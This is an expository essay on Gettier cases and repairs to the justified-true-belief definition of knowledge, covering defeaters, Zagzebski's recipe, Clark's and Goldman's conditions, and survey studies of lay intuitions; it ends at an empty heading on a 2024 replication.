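# Gettier cases, the indefeasibility condition on knowledge, and their formalization in logics with justification terms

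## The justified-true-belief definition and Gettier's two cases

A Gettier case is an example in which someone has a true, well-supported belief but does not seem to know. The philosopher Edmund Gettier published two such cases in 1963 as an objection to the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Philosophers have been trying to repair or replace that view ever since. In 1969, Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed one repair, the indefeasibility condition, under which a person knows something only if no truth she has missed would defeat her justification. From 2007, the logician Sergei Artemov and others formalized such cases and repairs in justification logic, a family of formal languages whose formulas contain a symbol for the reason behind a belief.

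### Defining knowledge

The justified-true-belief definition concerns only knowledge that something is so, expressed as "S knows that p", where S is a person and p is a proposition such as "Vienna is the capital of Austria". It does not cover knowing a city or knowing how to ride a bicycle. To define knowledge in the sense Gettier had in mind is to list conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. A condition is necessary if nobody can know that p without meeting it, and the conditions are together sufficient if nobody can meet them all without knowing that p. For example, having four equal sides is necessary for being a square but not sufficient, since a slanted rhombus also has four equal sides.

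Such a definition has to hold in every possible case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) explains. Even if its conditions fit every knower who has ever lived, it would fail if we could describe a possible person who met them and did not know. An invented story, even a contrived one, can therefore refute a definition of knowledge.

On the justified-true-belief (JTB) definition, S knows that p exactly when p is true, S believes p, and S is justified in believing p. The first two conditions are needed because nobody can know something false, such as that 84 is prime, or something they don't believe. Believing p here means having settled the question, not just thinking p likely. The third condition excludes lucky guesses. Someone who is convinced for no reason that a tossed coin will land tails does not know it will, even if it does. Being justified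 in this sense does not require ever having argued for the belief. Most people know that five plus five equals ten, though they would be at a loss to argue for it.

In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) presented this definition alongside two versions from then-recent books. Roderick Chisholm wrote that S knows that p when S accepts p, S has adequate evidence for p, and p is true. A. J. Ayer's conditions were that p is true, S is sure that p is true, and S has the right to be sure. Philosophers have mostly followed Gettier in treating "believes", "accepts" and "is sure" as interchangeable here.

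Ayer's third condition, the right to be sure, is the least familiar of these. In *Knowing as Having the Right to be Sure*, he imagines a superstitious man who has walked under a ladder, is certain that misfortune will follow, and turns out to be right. The man did not know, because he had no right to be certain. Ayer declined to say in general what earns that right. He allowed that someone who kept predicting lottery results correctly might have it without following any method, and he thought it a mistake to write the ways of earning it into the definition. His definition therefore leaves open what justification consists in, so an objection that worked only against a particular theory of justification would not refute it.

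Philosophers disagree about how widely any such definition was held before 1963. Turri, in *In Gettier's wake*, quotes a 2001 textbook in which Laurence BonJour says that virtually every philosopher seriously concerned with knowledge, from Descartes to the middle of the twentieth century, took some version of it for granted. Dutant (2015), in *The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis*, rejects this history. He argues that the older tradition counted a belief as knowledge only if it had a mark that no false belief could have and that an attentive believer could recognise, which is much more than justification in the modern sense. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, traces definitions like Gettier's target to Britain in the 1940s. Ayer proposed one in a 1947 lecture, and in 1952 Gilbert Ryle remarked that there was "quite a vogue" for them. In 1949 the Oxford philosopher A.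 D. Woozley still used "the traditional view" to mean the doctrine that knowledge and belief are different in kind and that neither can be defined in terms of the other.

The revisers seem to have the stronger case, and Gettier himself spoke only of attempts made "in recent years". But as Hazlett (2014) points out in *The maturation of the Gettier problem*, the problem's importance does not depend on who held the definition.

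### Two assumptions

Gettier argued that justified true belief is not sufficient for knowledge, but he did not deny that it is necessary. His argument needs both of the assumptions about justification that he stated before presenting his cases.

One of Gettier's assumptions is that justification is fallible, so a person can be justified in believing something false. He meant justification in whatever sense knowledge requires it, which rules out the reply that people are "justified" in false beliefs only in some looser, everyday sense. The definitions themselves support this assumption, since they would not need a separate truth condition if justification guaranteed truth.

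Norman Malcolm had illustrated the assumption with an example that Verhaegh retells. A woman choosing a walk with friends says she knows there will be water in a certain gorge, because she saw plenty there that morning. If they go and find water, nobody would hesitate to say that she knew, but if the gorge is dry, she only believed it. Her evidence is the same in both cases, so if it was good enough for knowledge when the water was there, evidence good enough for knowledge can also support a falsehood. Malcolm directed the graduate programme at Cornell when Gettier studied there, and Gettier named him as the dominant influence on his philosophical development, so it is not surprising that the 1963 paper takes fallibility for granted in a single sentence.

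The other assumption is that deduction preserves justification. If S is justified in believing P, P entails Q (that is, Q cannot be false if P is true), and S deduces Q from P and accepts Q as a result, then S is justified in believing Q. The principle applies only when S sees the connection and believes Q because of it, so excellent grounds for the axioms of geometry do not by themselves justify a student in believing a theorem she has never derived.

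### Case I: the job and the ten coins

Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will be selected in the end. Ten minutes ago Smith also counted the coins in Jones's pocket (Gettier does not explain why), and there were ten. Smith therefore has strong evidence for a two-part proposition: Jones will get the job, and Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He sees what follows from it, and on that basis he comes to believe:

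> The man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.

The conclusion follows from the two-part proposition, because if Jones is the man who will get the job, then whatever is true of Jones's pocket is true of that man's pocket. Since Smith was justified in believing the proposition, he is also justified in believing the conclusion.

But the president's assurance was wrong, and Smith himself will get the job. Smith also has ten coins in his pocket, though he has never counted them. The two-part proposition is false because its first half is false. The conclusion is still true, because "the man who will get the job" refers to Smith.

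Smith's conclusion meets all three conditions of the definition, but Gettier took it to be equally clear that Smith does not know it. His reason was that the conclusion is true because of the number of coins in Smith's own pocket, and Smith has no idea what that number is. Smith relied on a count of the coins in the pocket of another person, who he wrongly believed would be hired. If Smith had been carrying nine coins, he would have had the same evidence and the same belief, but the belief would have been false.

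### Case II: Jones's Ford, or Brown in Barcelona

In the second story Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. For as long as Smith can remember, Jones has owned a car, and always a Ford, and he has just offered Smith a lift while driving one. Smith has another friend, Brown, and has no idea where Brown is. He picks three place names at random and forms three propositions:

- Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Boston.
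- Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Barcelona.
- Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Brest-Litovsk.

An "or" statement of this kind is true if at least one of its halves is true, so each of the three follows from "Jones owns a Ford" alone. Smith sees this and accepts all three. Doing so is odd but not a mistake, and Gettier describes Smith as "completely justified" in believing each.

Jones does not in fact own a Ford; he is driving a rented car. Brown, by coincidence, is in Barcelona. Smith's belief that Jones owns a Ford is therefore false, but the proposition that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona is true because of its second half, for which Smith had no evidence. As in the first case, Gettier concluded that Smith has a justified true belief but does not have knowledge.

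Smith inferred all three propositions from the same evidence by the same reasoning. The two about Boston and Brest-Litovsk are false, though Gettier draws no conclusion from this. The third is true only because Brown happens to be in Barcelona, and nothing in Smith's evidence or reasoning sets it apart from the other two.

Such examples are older than Gettier. Bertrand Russell gave one in 1912, about a man who is right about the first letter of a prime minister's name for the wrong reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes another, written around 770 by the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, in which thirsty travellers run towards a mirage and happen to find water there under a rock. Dutant notes that Russell used his example to show that true belief is not enough for knowledge. Gettier used his cases to argue that justified true belief is not enough either.

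### What it would cost to drop an assumption

Someone can keep the definition by giving up fallibility and holding that a false belief can never be justified in the sense knowledge requires. Then Smith was never justified in believing that Jones would get the job, since the president's word left it open that Jones would not. Smith therefore has no justification to carry over to his conclusion by deduction, and he has no infallible support for it from anywhere else. The definition now implies, as Gettier held, that Smith does not know his conclusion, so the case is no longer a counterexample. Dutant observes that philosophers of the older, infallibilist kind would have had no trouble with Gettier's cases for this reason.

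The infallibilist rule also denies knowledge in ordinary cases. In a version of Case I where the president was right and Jones does get the job, Smith has the same testimony and has made the same count of coins, but nothing odd has happened. Most of us would say that this Smith knows who will be hired. But his evidence still does not exclude a change of mind by the board, so on the infallibilist rule he does not know. Hardly any evidence from testimony, memory or ordinary observation would pass. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* gives the standard objection that, since we rarely if ever have infallible support for anything, the proposal would imply that we know next to nothing. Some have been willing to accept this conclusion, and the encyclopedia lists Peter Unger and Lehrer, both writing in 1971, among those with doubts about fallible justification. A milder sceptic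 can add that we are still reasonable in believing many things we do not know. The conclusion was especially awkward for the philosophers Gettier was answering. On Dutant's account, Malcolm, Ayer and Chisholm had turned to fallible justification precisely because the infallible kind led to scepticism, so they could hardly return to the infallible kind to save the definition.

The alternative is to give up the deduction principle. Fred Dretske has argued, on independent grounds, that justification does not always survive a deduction, and Turri describes Dretske's example of a thermometer that reads twenty-one degrees. The reading is a reason to believe that the room is at twenty-one degrees. If the room is at twenty-one degrees, it follows that the room is not at eighteen degrees with the thermometer misreporting it as twenty-one. Yet Dretske thinks the reading is no reason to believe this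 second claim, since a thermometer gives no information about whether it is misreporting. If justification can be lost in a deduction, perhaps it is lost when Smith infers his true belief from his false one, and then Smith has a true belief without justification.

Rejecting the principle that deduction preserves justification blocks Gettier's argument as he stated it, since he needed the principle to get from Smith's justified premise to his justified conclusion. But to rescue the definition, a defender of JTB also has to show that Smith's deductions are among those that fail to preserve justification, and they seem unlikely to be. In Case II, "Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Barcelona" is weaker than "Jones owns a Ford", because it can be false only if Jones does not own a Ford. It is hard to believe that Smith could be reasonable in believing the stronger statement but unreasonable in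 accepting the weaker one only because he inferred it. This would also make deduction useless for extending what we have reason to believe, at least until someone explained which steps preserve justification.

A narrower restriction would allow inference to pass on justification only when the premise is true. Smith would then be justified in believing that Jones owns a Ford, but not in believing anything he infers from that. Smith cannot tell, however, whether the premise is true. Two people with the same evidence and reasoning could differ in whether their conclusions were justified because of a rental agreement neither had seen. One can hold this view, but it makes justification depend on hidden facts, which the definition had left to the truth condition. Most philosophers have instead kept both assumptions and looked for something else that Smith lacks.

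### Losing a justification by learning more

New information can also take away fallible support, and many of the later repairs use this property. Suppose a reliable source tells Smith that Jones owns no car and has rented the Ford for the week. Smith still has all his earlier evidence, including his memories of Jones's earlier Fords and the offer of a lift. But together with the new fact, this evidence no longer supports the belief that Jones owns a Ford, so the Barcelona proposition loses its support too. Smith might go on believing that proposition, but he would no longer be justified.

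Adding premises to a valid deduction never makes it invalid, because the original premises still entail the conclusion. When Smith hears about the rental, his inference from "Jones owns a Ford" to the "or" statement remains valid, but he loses his support for the premise. Only a fallible justification can be lost this way, because no truth added to an infallible one could leave the belief's truth in doubt.

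In both of Gettier's cases, Smith keeps his justification only because he never learns a certain truth. In Case I, it is that Jones will not get the job, and in Case II, that Jones owns no Ford. Philosophers call such a truth a defeater. Lehrer and Paxson's condition on knowledge depends on this term, which needs a more exact definition than "a truth that would spoil the justification".

Case I already shows part of the difficulty. If Smith learns that he, and not Jones, will be hired, he loses his reason for thinking that the successful man has ten coins in his pocket, since he has not counted his own. If he then counts his coins and finds ten, he is again justified in his original belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recognises this in a version of the case where Smith is aware of both facts. Whether Smith's belief remains justified therefore depends on which truths we imagine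 him learning, and how many of them at once.

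## How to construct a Gettier case, and which simple repairs it defeats

Gettier presented two cases without giving a method for constructing more. Linda Zagzebski's *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (1994) provides such a method. It starts with a belief that has enough justification for knowledge but is false through bad luck. It then adds some good luck that makes the belief true without changing the justification. The result is a justified true belief that is true only by chance.

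Turri also describes a narrower recipe, from Richard Feldman, in which someone deduces a true conclusion from a justified false belief. Both of Gettier's cases fit it. Zagzebski's recipe doesn't require deduction, so it also produces cases in which the belief comes from perception or testimony.

### A worked example

Ana works in a large office building. At 10:30 she looks at a courier's website, which lists a parcel for her as delivered to the front desk at 10:14. A photograph shows the box on the desk with her name on the label. The desk staff keep parcels until their owners collect them, and they haven't lost one in six years. So Ana believes that there is a parcel for her at the front desk. If the box is still there, she surely knows this.

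The next step is to add bad luck. At 10:20 a driver collecting the outgoing post took Ana's box by mistake, and the desk holds nothing else for her. Her belief is false, but her evidence has not changed, so she is still justified.

By good luck, Ana's brother, who she thinks is abroad, came by at nine and left a birthday present for her at the desk. Her belief that there is a parcel for her there is therefore true. Her justification has not changed, because she has learned nothing about the driver or her brother. But all her reasons concern the box, and she is right only because of the present.

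It helps to check the case right after the bad luck. If a reader objects at that point that Ana should not have been so sure, Ana needs better evidence. The good luck must also stay out of her evidence. If the photograph had happened to show the present with her name on it, she would have had a sound reason for her belief.

*Gettier Cases and Gettier-Style Epistemic Luck* (2015) argues that following the recipe is neither necessary nor sufficient for producing a Gettier case. A small change to Ana's story shows how it might not be sufficient. Suppose there is no present, but the driver notices his mistake and puts the box back at 10:25. Bad luck made Ana's belief false and good luck made it true again, but the box is now where she thinks it is, and it is much less clear that she lacks knowledge.

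### Zagzebski's argument

Zagzebski used the recipe to argue that nearly every definition of knowledge as true belief plus something else, X, will fail. X could be justification, reliable eyesight, or several conditions together.

1. Suppose that X does not guarantee truth. Then someone could have a false belief that has as much X as knowledge requires.
2. Change the story so that some fact unconnected with X makes the belief true. The belief still has just as much X.
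3. The belief is now true and has X, but it might just as well have been false, so it is not knowledge.
4. Therefore true belief plus X is not sufficient for knowledge.

One of Zagzebski's targets was Alvin Plantinga, who had claimed that Gettier cases trouble only theories on which believers can be aware of what justifies their beliefs. In his theory, X is "warrant", which a belief has when the believer's faculties work properly in the environment they were designed for. Zagzebski imagines Mary, who sees a man in her husband's usual chair, fifteen feet away in dim light, and believes that her husband is in the living room. She has correctly identified him this way many times. This time the man is her husband's brother, who she has strong reason to think is in Australia. But her husband is also in the room, on the other side, where she can't see him.

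Plantinga could reply that Mary was a little careless, so her belief had too little warrant for knowledge. But she was no more careless than usual, so her correct identifications on other evenings would also have too little warrant, and people would know much less than Plantinga supposed.

The argument is weakest at step 2, which assumes that we can make the belief true without changing whether X holds. We can if X is good evidence or good eyesight. But if X is the condition that the fact itself caused the belief, the recipe cannot begin, because a false belief has no corresponding fact to cause it. Zagzebski accepts this, because her conclusion covers only definitions that leave a gap between X and truth.

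### Closing the gap

One reply is therefore to close the gap between justification and truth. In 1974, Robert Almeder argued that nobody can be justified in believing something false, because settling whether a belief is justified involves settling whether it is true. Zagzebski finds this implausible. We can often find out whether something is true without considering anyone's justification for believing it. And even if checking a justification always included checking the truth, it would not follow that a justified belief must be true.

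Almeder's view also has the familiar drawback of giving up fallible justification. Either hardly any ordinary evidence is good enough to justify a belief, or whether Ana is justified depends on a driver she never saw. In both cases the truth condition becomes redundant, and knowledge is simply justified belief.

Norton, in *Epistemic Fallibilism*, also reduces knowledge to well-justified belief, but he keeps justification fallible. On this account, Gettier cases are no longer a problem, because Ana does know that there is a parcel for her. But she also knows it in the version where there is no parcel, and most philosophers will not accept that anyone can know something false.

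Another repair leaves justification fallible and adds a separate condition to close the gap between justification and truth. Zagzebski considers the requirement that no further truth would destroy the believer's justification. A false belief cannot meet a strong version of this requirement, since one of the truths the believer could learn is that she is wrong. Zagzebski calls such a condition unreasonably strong, because together with justification it entails truth. This objection seems mild, since Ana's evidence can remain as fallible as before and the only loss is that the truth condition becomes redundant.

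Weaker versions, which count only the counter-evidence a person could reasonably get, do allow Gettier cases. Zagzebski's Dr Jones believes that her patient has virus X. He has all the symptoms and very high antibody levels, and no other known virus fits. In fact, an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies remain from an old infection. But he has also just caught virus X, too recently for it to have had any effect. Dr Jones's belief is true, and no evidence she could reasonably get counts significantly against it, but she does not know that he has virus X.

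### Requiring that no ground be false

All of Dr Jones's evidence is true, which is a problem for one of the earliest repairs. In 1963 Michael Clark proposed adding to the JTB definition that the belief must be "fully grounded". *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (Goldman, 1967) explains that this requires each of the person's grounds to be true, and each of the grounds for those grounds, and so on. The condition easily rules out knowledge in Gettier's second case, where Smith's ground is the false belief that Jones owns a Ford.

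According to *Outline of Clark's "Knowledge and Grounds"* (2012), Clark also saw that the grounds in a Gettier case need not entail the conclusion. Suppose Smith correctly believes that Jones owns a Ford because Brown, who is usually reliable, told him so, but Brown has confused Jones with someone else. Smith's immediate ground, that Brown told him, is true. The mistake is in Brown's reason for saying it, so it matters that Clark's condition also covers the grounds behind Smith's immediate one.

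However, the condition is too strict. In an example from Keith Lehrer, Smith believes that someone in his office owns a Ford because he believes that two people who work there, Jones and Brown, each own one. He is wrong about Brown's car but knows that Jones works there and owns a Ford. Smith therefore clearly knows that someone in the office owns a Ford, though one of his grounds is false. Goldman adds that a belief may rest on seventeen background assumptions, sixteen of which are true and support it well enough on their own.

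The obvious amendment is to forbid only false grounds that the belief needs to be justified. Lehrer's Smith would still be justified without his false belief about Brown, but in Gettier's second case, Smith has no other justification once we remove his false belief that Jones owns a Ford.

The amended condition is also too weak. Evidence that falls short of proof can be entirely true and still support a falsehood, so the recipe can still produce a Gettier case. Ana can have true beliefs about the delivery notice and the staff's excellent record, and conclude directly from them that there is a parcel for her, without ever thinking that the box is still at the desk.

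John Turk Saunders and Narayan Champawat published an objection of this kind in 1964. Brown correctly tells Smith that Jones has always owned a Ford. The next day Jones sells it, and an hour later he wins another in a raffle. Smith still believes that Jones owns a Ford, and is right by luck. Goldman thinks Clark could have answered that Smith also assumed that Jones's owning a Ford yesterday would result in his owning one today. This assumption is false, so Smith does have a false ground.

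Turri's Lucky Lamb case is harder to answer, at least in the version given in *Defeasibility and Gettierization* (de Almeida and Fett 2015). Dr Lamb's student Linus tells her that he owns a Lamborghini. He shows her the title, gives her a ride and keeps the car in his garage. He is lying to impress her. The car belonged to a cousin with the same name and date of birth, who asked him to look after it during a trip. But the cousin has since died and, unknown to Linus, left him the car. Dr Lamb's belief that Linus owns a Lamborghini is justified and true, but she seems not to know it.

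De Almeida and Fett argue that Dr Lamb need not have relied on the false premise that Linus was being sincere, because she need not have considered his sincerity at all. She could have reasoned from the true premises that Linus behaves just like someone who owns the car and that she has no evidence of deceit. De Almeida and Fett credit Feldman with publishing the first Gettier case that uses only true premises, in 1974.

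Clark's defender could borrow Goldman's answer and say that Dr Lamb must at least have assumed that Linus behaves like an owner because he is one. She may have, but people make many unspoken assumptions about where their evidence comes from, and they sometimes know what they conclude from it even though some of those assumptions are false. The defender would have to say which assumptions count as grounds, without just picking the ones whose falsity prevents knowledge.

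### Can a false premise yield knowledge?

Other philosophers have questioned whether an essential false premise rules out knowledge. Ted Warfield's best-known example, from 2005, concerns a speaker who counts his audience, gets 53, and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. There are only 52 people, because one person changed seats and he counted them twice. Surely he knows that he has enough handouts. In Peter Klein's example, from 2008, a man infers that he has an appointment on Monday from his belief that his secretary told him so on Friday. The secretary actually told him on Thursday.

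*Knowledge from Non-Knowledge* (de Almeida and Fett 2019), a review of Federico Luzzi's book of the same title, traces the discussion to a few remarks by Risto Hilpinen in 1988 and gives Klein most of the credit for reviving it. On Klein's account, which Elgin summarises in *Epistemically Useful Falsehoods*, a false step does not prevent knowledge if the person's reasoning is close enough to a line of reasoning that uses only truths.

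Defenders of the older view describe these as cases of knowledge despite a falsehood. Montminy, in *Knowledge Despite Falsehood*, argues that the false premise is not essential to the knowledge. Ball and Blome-Tillmann, in *Counter Closure and Knowledge despite Falsehood*, say the knowledge rests instead on the speaker's tacit belief that there are about 53 people in the room. Their test is to imagine that someone who had counted fifteen times told him the number was certainly not 53. He would not start worrying about his handouts.

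They contrast the speaker with Bill, who is packing for Toronto in March. Bill looks up the average low in Celsius, misremembers how to convert it, and makes several typing errors. He gets 18 degrees Fahrenheit and concludes that he will need his winter coat. He will need it, but he does not know this, because he really is relying on a wrong number, and without the typing errors he would have left the coat at home.

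Warfield had anticipated the idea of a true substitute for a false belief and thought it would count Gettier cases as knowledge. Suppose a man mistakes a toy in the yard for a dog and concludes that there is an animal in the yard. His conclusion is true because a squirrel is hiding behind a bush. His justified false belief that there is a dog in the yard entails the true claim that there is a dog or a squirrel in the yard. If any true substitute is enough for knowledge, he knows that there is an animal there.

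Ball and Blome-Tillmann answer that the substitute must itself be known, and that the conclusion must rest on it. This is a fair defense of their principle that deduction yields knowledge only when the premises are known. It is less useful for repairing the JTB definition, because a definition of knowledge cannot use the word "known". Bernecker (2022) argues that such cases cannot be explained away.

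Luzzi accepts cases like Warfield's, but adds one in which the premise is true and still not known. Ingrid hears the television, which is normally a reliable sign that her flatmate Humphrey is in the lounge. She concludes that he is there, and therefore in the house. Unknown to her, Humphrey leaves the lounge whenever football is on, and the World Cup has started. She happens to hear the television during the only minute of the day without football, so she is right about the lounge only by luck. But Humphrey is also agoraphobic and would leave the house only in an emergency that she would notice, so she could hardly have been wrong about the house. Luzzi concludes that she knows Humphrey is in the house without knowing he is in the lounge.

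Ingrid's premise is true, so the case is consistent with Clark's rule, but it challenges the idea behind the rule, that a conclusion can be no better than its premises. *Defeating Luzzi's dilemma* disputes the verdict, arguing that news of Humphrey's aversion to football would take away Ingrid's only reason. His agoraphobia would be a good reason to think he is at home, but she has never heard of it, and it is hard to see how a reason she does not have could give her knowledge.

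So the case against Clark does not depend on how this dispute ends. Lehrer's example rules out a ban on all false grounds. Warfield's speaker may well be relying on "about 53", in which case a ban on only essential false grounds survives his example. But that ban still allows the belief in the Dr Lamb case to count as knowledge.

### Requiring a causal connection

Goldman required a causal connection between a belief and the fact that makes it true, rather than a restriction on the believer's premises. In Gettier's second case, the fact that Brown is in Barcelona makes Smith's belief true but has nothing to do with why Smith holds it. If Smith had based the belief on a letter from Brown with a Barcelona postmark, he might have known it was true. Goldman applied this requirement only to empirical knowledge, because he thought the traditional definition was adequate for other knowledge.

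In his main example, someone sees solidified lava around the countryside and concludes that a nearby mountain erupted centuries ago. If the eruption left the lava there, she knows that it erupted. But suppose a man removed all the lava after the eruption, and a century later another man, who had never heard of the eruption, put lava in the same places to make it look as if there had been one. She has the same evidence and her belief is still true, but the eruption is not a cause of her belief, so she does not know.

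Goldman calls the connection between fact and belief Pattern 1 when the fact is a cause of the belief, as in the ordinary lava case. Pattern 1 cannot account for knowledge of the future, since future events do not cause present beliefs. Suppose a friend says on Sunday that he intends to go downtown on Monday, and he does. His intention caused both the trip and your belief that he would make it. Goldman calls a connection through a common cause Pattern 2. If the friend had changed his mind but a kidnapper had then forced him downtown at gunpoint, his intention would not have caused the trip, and you would not have known about it in advance.

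A causal chain from a fact to a belief is not enough for knowledge. Goldman imagines a reporter who sees an event and writes an accurate story, into which the printer accidentally inserts a "not". A reader overlooks the word and comes to believe the truth. The event caused his belief, but he is wrong about how, because he thinks the paper printed what the reporter wrote. Goldman therefore requires that a person who relies on inference correctly reconstruct the important links in the chain. In his final definition, S knows that p exactly when the fact that p is causally connected in an "appropriate" way with S's believing it. Appropriate connections include perception, memory, and a chain of either pattern that the person has correctly reconstructed by well-supported inferences.

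This definition handles Ana, whose present played no part in her belief. It also handles Dr Lamb, but only because of the reconstruction requirement. Linus came to drive the car, and to inherit it, because his cousin owned it, so the two facts have a common cause, as in Pattern 2. But Dr Lamb thinks that Linus is driving the car because he owns it, and so reconstructs the causal chain incorrectly.

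The requirement that the believer get the causal story right also helps against an objection that Turri raises. Shep sees a dog disguised as a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden behind the dog, and a farmer disguised the dog only because there was a sheep in the field. The fact has caused Shep's belief, but he still does not know. This refutes an account that requires only a causal connection between the fact and the belief, but Goldman can reply that Shep has the causal story wrong.

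The reply does not apply when the person makes no inference that could be wrong. *Defeating Luzzi's dilemma* cites Goldman's own later case of a driver who sees a real barn in an area full of fake ones. The barn causes his belief in the usual way, yet many philosophers deny that he knows it is a barn.

Goldman's treatment of general facts is another weak point. The fact that all men are mortal does not seem to be the kind of thing that causes beliefs. He answers that the deaths of particular men cause the belief, and that the general fact counts as a cause too because it is logically related to them. But suppose Eva opens eleven bottles from a crate of twelve, finds red wine in each, and concludes that all twelve are red. A waiter had swapped the twelfth for a white, and a guest later replaced the white with a red of his own. The eleven bottles caused her belief and her inference was good,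 so Goldman's rule seems to count it as knowledge, even though she looks just as lucky as Ana.

The traditional definition also fails for mathematics, where Goldman proposed keeping it. A student reads in a normally reliable table that 1,009 is prime, which it is. The table's compiler had wrongly listed it as composite, but a typesetter accidentally reversed the mistake. The student has a justified true belief, but she got the right answer only because two errors cancelled out.

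The word "appropriate" is unclear even for ordinary empirical beliefs. Goldman leaves his list of appropriate processes open and admits that it is hard to say in general which links in a causal chain are important enough that a person must get them right. Without a rule, we often have to decide whether someone knows before we can tell whether her causal connection was appropriate.

### Checking a new case

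A constructed case should be used against a definition only if the person would have known without either piece of luck. Otherwise, the justification was too weak from the start. If Ana had seen no delivery notice and was merely hoping for a parcel that week, she would still have been right because of her brother's present, but only by a lucky guess, which the JTB definition already excludes.

The next step is to cross out every reason that the bad luck spoils and check whether a sound one remains. If Ana's brother had told her the night before that he would leave something at the desk, she would have had a second, sound reason, and she would know, like Lehrer's Smith. This fault is easy to miss because readers fill in reasons that a story does not mention, as they may do with Warfield's speaker. Gettier guarded against it by saying that Smith had no idea where Brown was.

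The luck must also affect whether the belief is true, because luck in getting evidence does not rule out knowledge. Ana may have seen the delivery notice only because she clicked on the wrong link, but that would not stop her from knowing about the box if it were still there.

Finally, a case meant to refute a repair must satisfy the condition that the repair adds. If Dr Lamb reasons from the false premise that Linus is honest, her story still counts against the JTB definition, but Clark's condition correctly implies that she lacks knowledge. To use her story against Clark, we must have her reach her conclusion from true premises alone.

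## How to check the verdict that the person does not know

The stories of Smith's coins and Ana's parcel refute the JTB definition only if Smith and Ana lack knowledge. Gettier took his verdict to be clear, and Turri describes a "virtual consensus" behind it among professional philosophers. But most philosophers first learn of these cases in a class or textbook that tells them the answer, so their agreement might reflect their training. Since 2001, researchers have put such stories to people, most of whom have never studied philosophy.

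### Early surveys without controls

Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich started this work in 2001 with a survey, which *The folk conception of knowledge* (Starmans and Friedman, 2012) describes. College students from several cultural backgrounds read about Bob, who has seen his colleague Jill driving a Buick and so believes that she owns an American car. A thief has recently stolen the Buick, and Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill owns an American car or only believes it. Among the Western students, 26% said he knows, compared with 53% of the East Asian students and 61% of the Indian students.

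Weinberg, Nichols and Stich argued that variation of this kind would undermine important projects in epistemology. If the verdict on Bob depends on where people grew up, a philosopher needs some further reason to trust the verdict common in her own department.

Later researchers did not find this difference. According to *Gettier Across Cultures*, Turri gave Indian participants one of the 2001 stories in stages instead of all at once, and 85% of them said that the person did not know. Nagel, San Juan and Mar (2013), in *Lay Denial of Knowledge for Justified True Beliefs*, tested 208 Canadian undergraduates, about a third white and a quarter South Asian, and found no difference by ethnicity. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, list several other cross-cultural studies that found no difference, and consider the 2001 sample too small to be reliable.

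Starmans and Friedman's more basic objection was that the early surveys had no well-matched control stories, so nobody could tell what the participants were responding to. The Western students might have denied that Bob knows even if the thief had taken someone else's car, and some of those who granted knowledge might have granted it to anyone who felt sure.

### Comparing each story with a control

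Starmans and Friedman recruited 144 Americans online and gave each a story about Peter, who leaves a book and a watch on the coffee table in his locked apartment and goes to shower. In the Gettier version, a burglar replaces the watch with an identical one. In the false-belief version, the burglar replaces it with a dollar bill. As a control, some participants answered questions about the book, which nobody had moved. Everyone had to say whether Peter "really knows" or "only thinks" that the object is on the table.

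In the control version, 88% said that Peter knows, compared with 72% in the Gettier version and 11% in the false-belief version. With about fifty people in each group, the difference between 88% and 72% was of borderline statistical significance. Starmans and Friedman concluded that the ordinary concept of knowledge is roughly justified true belief, and that lay people and philosophers disagree about Gettier cases.

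However, Nagel and colleagues report that participants denied knowledge in two of the seven stories that Starmans and Friedman tested. In both, someone infers a truth from a justified false belief. Gettier's own cases have this structure, so these results give no reason to think that lay people disagree with him about Smith. Starmans and Friedman attribute the denials to the evidence being only "apparent", not to luck. But requiring knowledge to start from authentic evidence would already add a condition to the JTB definition.

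Nagel and colleagues doubted that the exception was so narrow. Each student in their study read sixteen short stories, which included ordinary true beliefs, false beliefs, and Gettier cases with and without a false premise. The researchers rotated the versions of each story among the students, so that, for example, some read a Gettier case where others read an ordinary true belief. In both kinds of Gettier case, the students rated the beliefs as justified but were less likely to call them knowledge than the matching ordinary true beliefs.

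### Which kinds of luck make a difference

Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw (2015) proposed in *Knowledge and Luck* that people react differently to different kinds of luck, which would make these results easier to reconcile. In the largest of their four experiments, 813 Americans each read one version of a story about Emma, who buys a stone from a diamond display, puts it in her pocket and leaves the shop. Participants then answered whether Emma knows, as she leaves, that there is a diamond in her pocket.

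| The stone Emma buys | What happens before she leaves | Participants who said she knows |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Nothing | 90% |
| Real | A thief tries to steal it and fails | 83% |
| Real | A thief steals it, and someone slips another diamond into her pocket | 55% |
| Real | A thief steals it, but her grandmother had long ago sewn a diamond into the pocket | 39% |
| Fake | A thief steals it, and someone slips a diamond into her pocket | 38% |
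| Fake | A thief steals it, but her grandmother had long ago sewn a diamond into the pocket | 19% |
| Fake | Nothing | 12% |

Peter's watch resembles the version in which a thief takes a real diamond and someone replaces it, and people were split on whether Emma knows in that case. Gettier's Barcelona case is closer to the version with the fake stone and the grandmother's diamond, because Smith never had contact with anything that made his belief true, and what does make it true is nothing like what he had in mind. Only 19% said that Emma knew in that version, not many more than when her belief was simply false.

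The table also gives evidence against a rival explanation of why people deny knowledge. Nagel and colleagues included stories in which nothing goes wrong but the reader is reminded of a possible error. For example, someone reads the time from a working clock, and the story adds that clocks sometimes break and that she has not checked this one. Participants were less willing to grant knowledge in these stories too. Perhaps readers who are thinking about a danger judge the character as if she should be thinking about it as well. If this fully explained the verdict in Gettier cases, the verdict would be a mistake about the character's point of view, and the JTB definition could survive. But the thief who fails is also a danger that Emma knows nothing about, and 83% still said that she knows. The large drops came only when something other than the stone she bought made her belief true.

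### The 2024 replication

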